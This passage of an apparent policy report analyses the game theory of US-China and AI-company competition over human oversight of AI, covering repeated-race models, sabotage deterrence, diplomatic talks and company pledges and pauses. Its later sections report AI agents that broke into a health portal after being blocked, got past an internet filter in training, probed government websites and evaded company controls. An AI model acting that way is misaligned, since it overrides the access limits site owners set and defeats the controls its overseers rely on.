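Catching a cheat is useful only if the state that catches it can respond. In most of the calculations so far, each state chose once, so nobody could punish a broken promise. In practice, governments, armies and laboratories make decisions about oversight repeatedly. If a state drops oversight this year, its rival may do the same next year, and the first state may then lose more than it gained, even in a prisoner's dilemma. The rival may also respond with sabotage or a military attack.

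### How repetition sustains restraint

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state got 3 points for dropping oversight alone, 2 if both sides kept it and 1 if both dropped it. Suppose two states play this game every year and follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each keeps oversight until the other drops it, then drops its own for good. A state that drops oversight first gains one point that year and loses one point in every later year, compared with keeping it. If there is always at least a 50 percent chance of another year, the game lasts at least one more year on average, so the expected loss is at least as large as the gain.

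The general result is the folk theorem. Drew Fudenberg, co-author of *Racing to Ruin*, and Eric Maskin proved a standard version in 1986. If players care enough about the future and the game has no known final round, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. Repetition therefore makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because players can also sustain many worse outcomes.

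In theory, the threat of retaliation can't sustain cooperation if both sides know which round is last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat in it. Since they will cheat then anyway, retaliation can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. However, when Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had students play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in the 1980s, most pairs learned to cooperate until shortly before the end. But as they gained experience, they began cheating earlier.

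The arrival of AGI would be a last round whose date nobody knows. This uncertainty helps, because neither state can be sure it will escape punishment. But a state that expects AGI very soon is in nearly the same position as a player who knows this is the last round.

### RAND's repeated race

Abraham and colleagues build this ending into a second version of their model. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, which here has nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe. If it does arrive, the states get the payoffs of the one-shot game. If it doesn't, they collect interim returns, such as income from products and incremental progress, and play again. Let u be the interim return to each state if both keep oversight, v the return if both drop it, and w the return to a state that drops it alone. With grim trigger, restraint holds if

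c + [p/(1 − p)](u − v) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(w − v)

The left side is how much better permanent restraint is than permanent racing. It consists of the avoided danger c and the extra interim returns, multiplied by the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. The right side is how much better a one-round head start is than racing from the beginning. If AGI arrives in that round, the cheater has a better chance of being first, and otherwise it collects the higher interim return.

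With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3 as before, the gain from dropping oversight alone is 1.2. Setting c = 0.5 makes a single choice a prisoner's dilemma. Let a round last a year, with u = 0.3, v = 0.2 and w = 0.6.

If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, interim returns last nine years on average. Permanent restraint is then worth 7 + 9 × 0.3 = 9.70. A side that cheats has a 10 percent chance of a payoff of 7.7 in the first year. Otherwise it collects 0.6 that year and then races. Racing is worth 6.5 + 9 × 0.2 = 8.3, which brings the total to 8.9. Cheating is therefore worth 0.1 × 7.7 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 8.78, and restraint holds. With a 50 percent chance each year, the same calculation gives 7.30 for restraint and 7.50 for cheating, so restraint fails.

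| Chance that AGI arrives each year | Both keep oversight | Cheat for a year, then both race | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9.70 | 8.78 | Yes |
| 30 percent | 7.70 | 7.61 | Yes |
| 50 percent | 7.30 | 7.50 | No |
| 90 percent | 7.03 | 7.64 | No |

The break-even point is a yearly chance of AGI arriving of about 35 percent. Cooperation gets harder as arrival nears because a state that defects has fewer years of interim returns to lose, and its head start is more likely to decide the race before the rival can react. If AGI were certain to arrive in the current round, the condition for cooperation would be the one-shot threshold. When the danger is greater, restraint holds at higher yearly chances. With c = 1, which is still a prisoner's dilemma if the states choose once, it holds until the chance reaches about 78 percent.

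These figures assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays the same, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions to relax. If the chance rises predictably, restraint may fail much earlier. Suppose both governments know that it will pass 35 percent in 2030 and that restraint will collapse then. In 2029, a government that cheats gains 0.7 if AGI arrives and 0.3 if it doesn't, and it faces the same race afterwards whether or not it cheated. Both therefore cheat in 2029, and by the same logic in every earlier year. This early failure doesn't happen if nobody can predict the date of the collapse. It also doesn't happen if c is above 1.2, because restraint is then an equilibrium even in the last round, and a return to racing remains a real threat until the end.

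A distant arrival of AGI favors restraint only if both states do better under careful development in the meantime. If unsupervised AI brings faster economic growth, v could be larger than u. With v = 0.4 and c = 1, restraint holds when AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving each year (7.3 against 7.1) but fails when the chance is 10 percent (9.7 against 9.9). In the second case, the states would give up growth for nine years on average to avoid a danger that comes only when AGI arrives. Governments that believe oversight only slows them down should therefore find restraint harder to sustain over a long wait.

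The response also has to come quickly. With a 10 percent yearly chance of AGI, cheating that the rival doesn't notice for three years is worth 9.60, slightly less than restraint. If it goes unnoticed for four years, it is worth 9.95, more than restraint. At 30 percent, cheating is worth more than restraint if it goes unnoticed for just two years. A quick response is hard to achieve for oversight, since a rival may never notice a missing approval step.

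Restraint is harder to sustain if states cannot respond to each other and each must choose one strategy until AGI arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint then requires careful development to bring higher interim returns (u) than cheating (w). With u = 0.3, w = 0.2 and c = 0.5, restraint holds only if the yearly chance of AGI is below 12.5 percent.

Grim trigger is also dangerous if monitoring is unreliable. If false alarms occurred in 5 percent of years, they would have a 40 percent chance of starting a permanent race within a decade. Abraham and colleagues present grim trigger as only one possible strategy. A more forgiving one would suit their model, because the danger c applies only if somebody is accelerating when AGI arrives. Two states that race for a year and then restore oversight have escaped it if AGI did not arrive in that year.

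Retaliation in kind should work better on the battlefield, because an army whose software can run with or without human approval could switch within days. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other in battle, partly because they feared retaliation. But the threat works only if an army has an unsupervised version ready, so each side would have to develop software that it promises not to use.

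### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Retaliating against a cheat by dropping one's own oversight makes everyone less safe. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different response. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so those states will threaten to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading training runs to destroying data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

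*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, adds that a state far enough ahead could interfere with its rivals' projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see an advantage in MAIM because mutual threats would slow both sides in a race, whereas each side wants to slow only the other.

The threat works only if the builder fears the attack and the other side would carry it out. The moratorium model shows how these conditions conflict. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, with defeat worth −1, building alone is worth 0.50 to the builder and −1.40 to the state that held back. Suppose that state notices the project too late to join the race, that an attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project and returning both sides to 0, and that nuclear war is worth −9, the same as an AI catastrophe.

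- The restrained state gains by attacking only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 10 percent.
- The builder is deterred only if that chance is above about 2 percent, since a 40 percent chance of success is otherwise still worth having.

Between those figures, the threat turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which neither side builds. If defeat is worth −5, the restrained state would attack even at a 45 percent chance of nuclear war. Fear of defeat makes a state less able to trust its rival but makes its threats of sabotage more believable. To be deterred, the builder must also expect to be caught. If an attack carries a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the builder is deterred only if it thinks an attack is at least 66 percent likely.

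### Detection, red lines and escalation

Critics doubt that real governments could meet these conditions. On detection, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Better surveillance might not solve this because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, AI-driven monitoring could also expose saboteurs and make covert operations harder. That would leave a state with only open attacks, which are the most likely to start a war.

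Red lines are a separate problem, because a state can see a rival's project clearly and still not know when to attack it. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that focuses on the danger of superintelligence, finds that the proposal falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

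Much of the concern about escalation comes from RAND. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's laboratories so nervously that it could easily misread them. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the 60 percent chance of success in the example is far too high for a conventional attack on a whole industry, although a single project might be easier to stop. An attack might also coincide with another dispute. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

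MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies. Mazarr explains that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Tan points out that nobody could strike back at a state that had already achieved dominance with AGI, so sabotage has to come before anyone knows whether the project would have worked. Mazarr also notes that a state that finishes its project before the attack could then prevent it.

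Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts it as a doctrine, and the task is to make those threats less dangerous. The original proposal includes measures for this, such as building data centres far from cities and not sabotaging ordinary AI services.

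That is a good answer to critics who think rejecting the doctrine would remove the danger, but it doesn't show that the threats would deter. A frightened government might well bomb a data centre, but the threat can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows in advance what would provoke an attack.

The most natural red line is AI research that runs without people, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard as especially destabilising. Dropping human oversight would then be the trigger for retaliation or sabotage. But AI research is being automated gradually, as Anthropic's index of AI-led research shows, so no single step would clearly cross the line.

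Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. If he is right, there is less reason to attack and no obvious last round, so ordinary retaliation would keep working for longer. If he is wrong, sabotage would be more tempting, but his objections to it about targets and red lines would still apply.

### When sabotage becomes routine

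Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will rarely have to be carried out. In Root's one-shot model, each country chooses sabotage, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each economy grows by 4 points if nobody interferes, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 0.5 points and its victim's by 2. A government that cares only about its own growth would never sabotage its rival. But if it values each point of lead over its rival as much as a point of growth, it will, because it gives up 0.5 points of growth for 1.5 points of lead. If both governments do this, each economy grows by only 1.5 points.

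| Sabotage game | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 4, 4 | 0.5, 5 |
| State sabotages | 5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states sabotage each other. In this example, they do so whenever a point of lead is worth more than a third of a point of growth. Rivalry over position causes the sabotage, even if neither side fears that the other's AI will escape.

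Root then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the contest less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually helps cooperation. With the payoffs in the table, grim trigger would sustain cooperation if the game had at least a 29 percent chance of continuing each year.

The wonder weapons are a likely explanation, because repetition helps only if cheating this year leaves the victim able to respond next year. If a year of successful sabotage gave a state a 75 percent chance of a weapon that ended the contest, its victim would have only a 25 percent chance of being able to punish it. Abraham and colleagues' model has the same weakness when AGI is near.

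Only Root's last version offers a way out, by adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. These could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Such cooperation need not extend to oversight, since Washington and Beijing could agree to keep advanced AI from terrorists and smaller states while each removed human approval from its own systems.

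### Do threats encourage oversight or secrecy?

A threat of sabotage encourages oversight only if oversight makes an attack less likely. Under MAIM it may not, because a rival would also fear a well-controlled superintelligence. A state whose leaders firmly control its AI might even look more dangerous, since they could direct it against their enemies. Human oversight would then protect a state from its own AI but not from a foreign attack, and the threat would mainly discourage states from building powerful AI at all.

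If a state decides to build anyway, the threat of attack may push it to drop oversight. Suppose its project needs 18 months with human review and nine months without it, and its rival needs a year to notice and organise an attack. The state can then finish before the attack only if it skips the review.

There is also some historical evidence that attacks lead states to hide their programmes. In a 2011 study, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme that was much harder for inspectors to see. One case is weak evidence, and a superintelligence project would be harder to hide than a laboratory because it would need far more electricity. But a state could secretly remove an approval step without building anything.

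Defending against attack can cause the same problem. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that the United States make its AI industry harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and hardening it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, without trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience makes defeat less terrible, so a state needs less trust in its rival. But inspectors cannot count data centres that are hidden from enemy bombers. Hardening and spare capacity would protect a project without hiding it, so they conflict less with verification.

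Smaller, reversible penalties suit oversight better than sabotage. The United States could ease its limits on chip sales to China in return for evidence that human review is working, and tighten them again if the evidence stopped. Neither country would have to risk war over an ambiguous software setting, and both could repair the damage from a mistaken accusation. Because the United States already restricts these sales, it has more room to offer relief than to threaten new limits.

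## What the United States, China and the AI companies have done

The United States and China have talked about human control of AI since 2023, while competing harder over chips, models and military software. Their conduct is a rough test of the two views. A government that regards oversight as a handicap would promise it only where it gives up nothing by doing so. A government in an assurance game would want promises that the other side can check, and would sometimes make concessions to get them. The leading AI companies face much the same choice among themselves, except that a single government could bind most of them by law.

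### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to American export controls. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme on whether the two countries have reached a turning point on AI, reports only that the delegations discussed the technology's risks and its global governance.

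Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser at the time, thinks the Chinese side sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That suspicion is reasonable for a country that is behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower at a gap of 0.2 wins 12 percent of the time if both sides are careful and 38 percent if it alone drops oversight, so joint caution preserves the leader's advantage. Washington had also been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which made a proposal for caution look like another way to hold China back. An official who thought runaway AI was a fantasy would have behaved much like one who feared it but refused to stay in second place, so it is hard to tell from the talks how seriously Beijing took the danger.

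Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries would develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to CCTV. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader commitment. Under CCTV's wording, software may still read the radars, judge whether an attack is under way and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. A president with less than ten minutes to decide might well follow the recommendation, so the accord does not guarantee oversight in practice.

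Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could do something together on AI. But neither gave anything up. A nuclear power gains very little by removing human approval if enough of its weapons can survive a first strike, so both governments would probably have kept people in charge without an agreement. That probably makes nuclear launch a harmony game. The accord is therefore a poor guide to what a government will do when restraint means giving something up. It still has some value, since it gives each side less reason to fear that the other has secretly automated its forces. Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but says it did not seem particularly interested.

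### A channel for incidents

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed the American and Chinese governments. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials discussed an emergency channel for AI before Trump travelled to Beijing in May. There, Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, so the name does not mean that the talks are about ASI.

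It is unclear what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson, also interviewed by VOA, would separate accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks and send anything that affects nuclear command straight to the two leaders.

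Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. According to CCTV, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June after the site had blocked it from collecting data. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. Without a report, a hotline between capitals would have been useless for most of that time, because neither government would have known about the break-in.

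The channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and a state can join it without keeping any human approval steps. It could still prevent an accident from becoming a war, since a power company under attack can't easily tell an escaped AI agent from a foreign army's hackers. Each report would also teach both governments something about the danger, and each would know that the other had learned it, which is the kind of common knowledge that states in an assurance game need.

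Commentators compare the channel to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI told CCTV that his company had discussed something similar. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders could reach each other. The hotline limited no weapons, but that August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. They agreed on limits quickly, but only where each side could see what the other was doing. The AI talks have not yet produced similar limits.

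Trade officials run these talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the September round, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of that month's economic and trade consultations. Having trade officials in charge would make it easier to exchange chip sales for evidence of human review. It also lets either side treat safety as one more thing to bargain over, and the Geneva talks had already shifted from safety to export controls.

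Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. UDN reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November. The channel was slow to take shape. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, had told CCTV by early October that he understood it was already operating, but Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian article on the November summit, said the two sides still had to define the details.

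Expectations for the November round were modest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most that relations would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET told VOA that the realistic aim was for each side to explain how it sees the risks.

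### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, and Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
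- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

Read literally, the first version covers a ship's defences with 43 seconds to stop a missile, and a drone that has lost its radio link. Both would often fail if "involved" means that a person must give approval at that moment. The other two versions cover only major actions, which usually take days to prepare. If planning takes 72 hours, a ten-minute approval adds about 0.2 percent to the total time. Most presidents would decide personally whether to start a war even without an agreement with another country. All three versions leave open how much the person must do.

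VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. Beijing's wording is broader and vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington used nearly the same words. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi had already spoken in similar terms at the White House in September, when he also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

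None of these statements mentions armies, targets or major operations. Chinese state television itself repeats the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for the Shenzhen commitment on military operations is an American official's interview. Xi's phrase could be read as a broader promise than Bessent's, because AI under human control would include AI in laboratories and power grids. But it is so general that a government could remove many approval steps and still claim to honour it.

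Trump's descriptions add little detail. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong article by 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November without giving further details. He also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

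An agreement this loose does little for trust, because nobody has specified what each state can expect its rival to do. If a Chinese battery fires without approval, the United States won't know whether China has broken the agreement, and China may not believe it agreed to anything.

### Conduct that fits a race

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few while they try to build their own chips. KJZZ reports that after the summit Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", could accept selling none, and would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

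A leading country might use these restrictions to widen its lead and gain time for careful testing. Limiting computing power can also reduce how much each side needs to trust the other's human reviewers. But a government with those aims would have reason to tell Beijing how it could get the limits eased. Bessent gave a different aim on CNBC: "We must stay ahead." He described the race and the military understanding as separate matters, and said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

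Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". Taken literally, this makes second place worthless. In RAND's formula, if first prize is worth 10 and a state has a 70 percent chance of winning when it alone drops oversight, reducing the value of second place from 4 to 0 raises the danger the state will accept from 1.2 to 2. Trump may not mean it literally, and at the same press conference he worried that the technology "may be too super". But a Chinese planner who hears both remarks will probably give more weight to the first, because the chip policy supports it.

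The administration also limits what talks can lead to. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump told the APEC summit in November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. In the spring, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. Talks have since begun, but that belief seems to persist.

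The military evidence is similar. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed a strategy that called for "AI-first" forces and promised to win the race in military AI, CCTV reports. On 30 September, less than a week after Xi's state visit, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. An army can use autonomous weapons within limits that people set, so the new command would not necessarily reduce oversight. However, two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and responsibility in the US military have not passed.

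The public evidence that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to make decisions faster comes mainly from foreign analysts such as Kitsch Liao and from the Chinese military writings that Elsa Kania studied. It shows an interest in speed, but not that commanders have given up approving decisions. Neither the Chinese nor the American military has told the other which decisions it leaves to software, so each has to guess from the other's budgets and speeches.

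One American incident supports the shared-interest view. According to CCTV, citing CNN, US forces prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The check protected the United States from its own mistake, whatever China's rules might be. The incident also shows that having a human involved is not enough, since the analyst had passed on the chatbot's error.

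### How Chinese officials and analysts see the race

American specialists disagree about whether China is trying to reach AGI first. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races, and care most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders are less convinced than Americans that AGI will transform the world, which is why loss of control seemed abstract to them in Geneva. Money also limits Chinese AI companies. In May 2026 OpenAI was worth nearly 800 billion dollars, while the leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about 20 billion.

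Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is indifferent. He says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that leaders of China's top laboratories complain about their lack of computing power. In his view, China trails because it lacks the means, not by choice. The newspaper adds that Beijing has a history of presenting itself as the weaker party in negotiations and winning concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese technology, says many Americans find it hard to believe that China has no secret AGI programme.

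How much Beijing wants AGI may matter more than how dangerous it thinks AGI is. In the moratorium model, a state that values winning at 1 stops wanting to build alone when it puts the risk at 10 percent, while a state that values winning at 0.1 stops at about 1 percent. A Chinese leadership with little interest in AGI would therefore hold back even if it put the risk at only 2 percent, provided that the United States held back too. If Remler is right, it would have to see a much higher risk before holding back. American officials can learn how much Beijing wants AGI from China's spending on computing power.

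Beijing seems to take the danger more seriously than it did in Geneva. Xi now speaks of human control at every summit with Trump. A state television programme told a national audience about the Hugging Face and Australian break-ins and featured Geoffrey Hinton. He argued that no country wants AI to take over, so rivals can cooperate to prevent it, as the superpowers did to avoid nuclear war. The programme also served Beijing's interests, since the failures it described at length were American. It is better evidence that Chinese leaders will discuss the problem than that they will slow their own laboratories.

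Chinese commentators object more to the terms of restraint than to restraint itself. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, as saying that Washington seems to want joint management of the risks while keeping its technological advantage. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that when the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. The same attitude appears in nuclear policy. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times considers talks among the three unfair and unrealistic at this stage, because China has far fewer weapons.

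One would expect such objections from the follower in an unequal assurance game, because the follower needs far more confidence in the leader than the leader needs in the follower. Washington can therefore talk about guardrails while tightening chip controls, but a new restriction three days before a summit is likely to reduce the trust that Beijing needs.

### What the companies promised

The leading companies have been more explicit than the governments that their caution depends on their rivals. Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a rewritten version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases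 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This is the handicap view, adopted by a company that has long presented itself as the cautious one. It resembles the rule in the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader holds back alone only when its chance of winning is above about 79 percent. In the earlier example of two three-year projects, a company two months ahead of its closest rival has a 55 percent chance of finishing first, so leaders would rarely meet that condition.

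Another weakness of the rule is that only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every company adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at a time, and in a close race none would. A promise to pause if competitors also paused would avoid this problem, because every company could meet the condition at once.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, moved towards that kind of promise in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, the Indian news agency ANI reported.

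Neither company has promised to go slower. Letting in evaluators barely slows them down, and coordinating the pace, which could slow them a lot, depends on others. But starting with evaluators makes sense if the companies are in an assurance game. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see whether people review what the AI does, which satellites can't. Evaluators could therefore give each company the confidence in its rivals that it needs before it slows down. How much they help will depend on whether they can publish what they find and whether the company can fire them.

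Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). In this report's terms, he thinks the companies are in a harmony game, where each has enough reason of its own to be careful, while Amodei thinks they are in an assurance game. Meta's delay is evidence for Zuckerberg's view. However, a company has a selfish reason to prevent only the harm it expects to bear, and OpenAI bore only part of the harm from the Hugging Face breach.

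Meta's leaders may disagree with one another. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed MAIM, wrote in a 22 November essay that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA reports that he urged researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

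### What the companies paused

The companies have also stopped some of their work, usually after their own systems misbehaved. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

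OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering the training and tool use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The company said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests.

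Whether these pauses hurt a company's chances enough to count as signals depends on their length and how close the race is to its end. The table again uses the two equal three-year projects and shows a company's chance of finishing first if it pauses while its rival continues. In the calculation, a pause delays the project by its full length, which probably overstates the setback, since researchers can move to other work.

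| Length of the pause | Finishing dates uncertain by 12 months | Finishing dates uncertain by four months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 49 percent | 47 percent |
| Three months | 43 percent | 30 percent |
| Six months | 36 percent | 14 percent |

A company loses between one and three percentage points by pausing for two weeks. Even a company determined to win the race might accept that loss to repair its reputation or fix a security flaw, so a two-week pause is weak evidence of restraint. A company could lose much more from an open-ended pause, especially if the companies are right that very powerful systems are near. OpenAI's second pause is therefore more informative, but only if it lasted long enough for competitors to gain from it.

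Self-interest also explains the pauses well. OpenAI's agents had disrupted its own services and research, led to lawsuits and a Senate investigation, and evaded its controls more than once. Continuing to train similar agents without better controls would have been bad management even for a company with no competitors. The pauses support the claim that oversight is sometimes in a company's own interest, but they are weak evidence that a company will hold back when the damage falls on a rival.

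### Three readings of the record

The most hopeful reading is that an assurance game is forming. Two governments that could barely discuss runaway AI in 2024 now have a dialogue, an agreed channel for incidents and a shared phrase about human control. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within days, as a player in such a game should. If this reading is right, the players should also start to make promises that others can check. The companies have begun to do so by agreeing to admit evaluators, but the governments have not.

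On a sceptical reading, most of this is cheap talk, meaning messages that senders give up nothing by sending. Cheap talk can help players in an assurance game, as it did for Russell Cooper's laboratory subjects. But in 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player may have reason to send a reassuring message even if it does not plan to cooperate. In an assurance game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a state that intends to drop oversight gets 2 if its rival keeps it and 1 if its rival drops it too, so it would give the same assurances as a sincere state.

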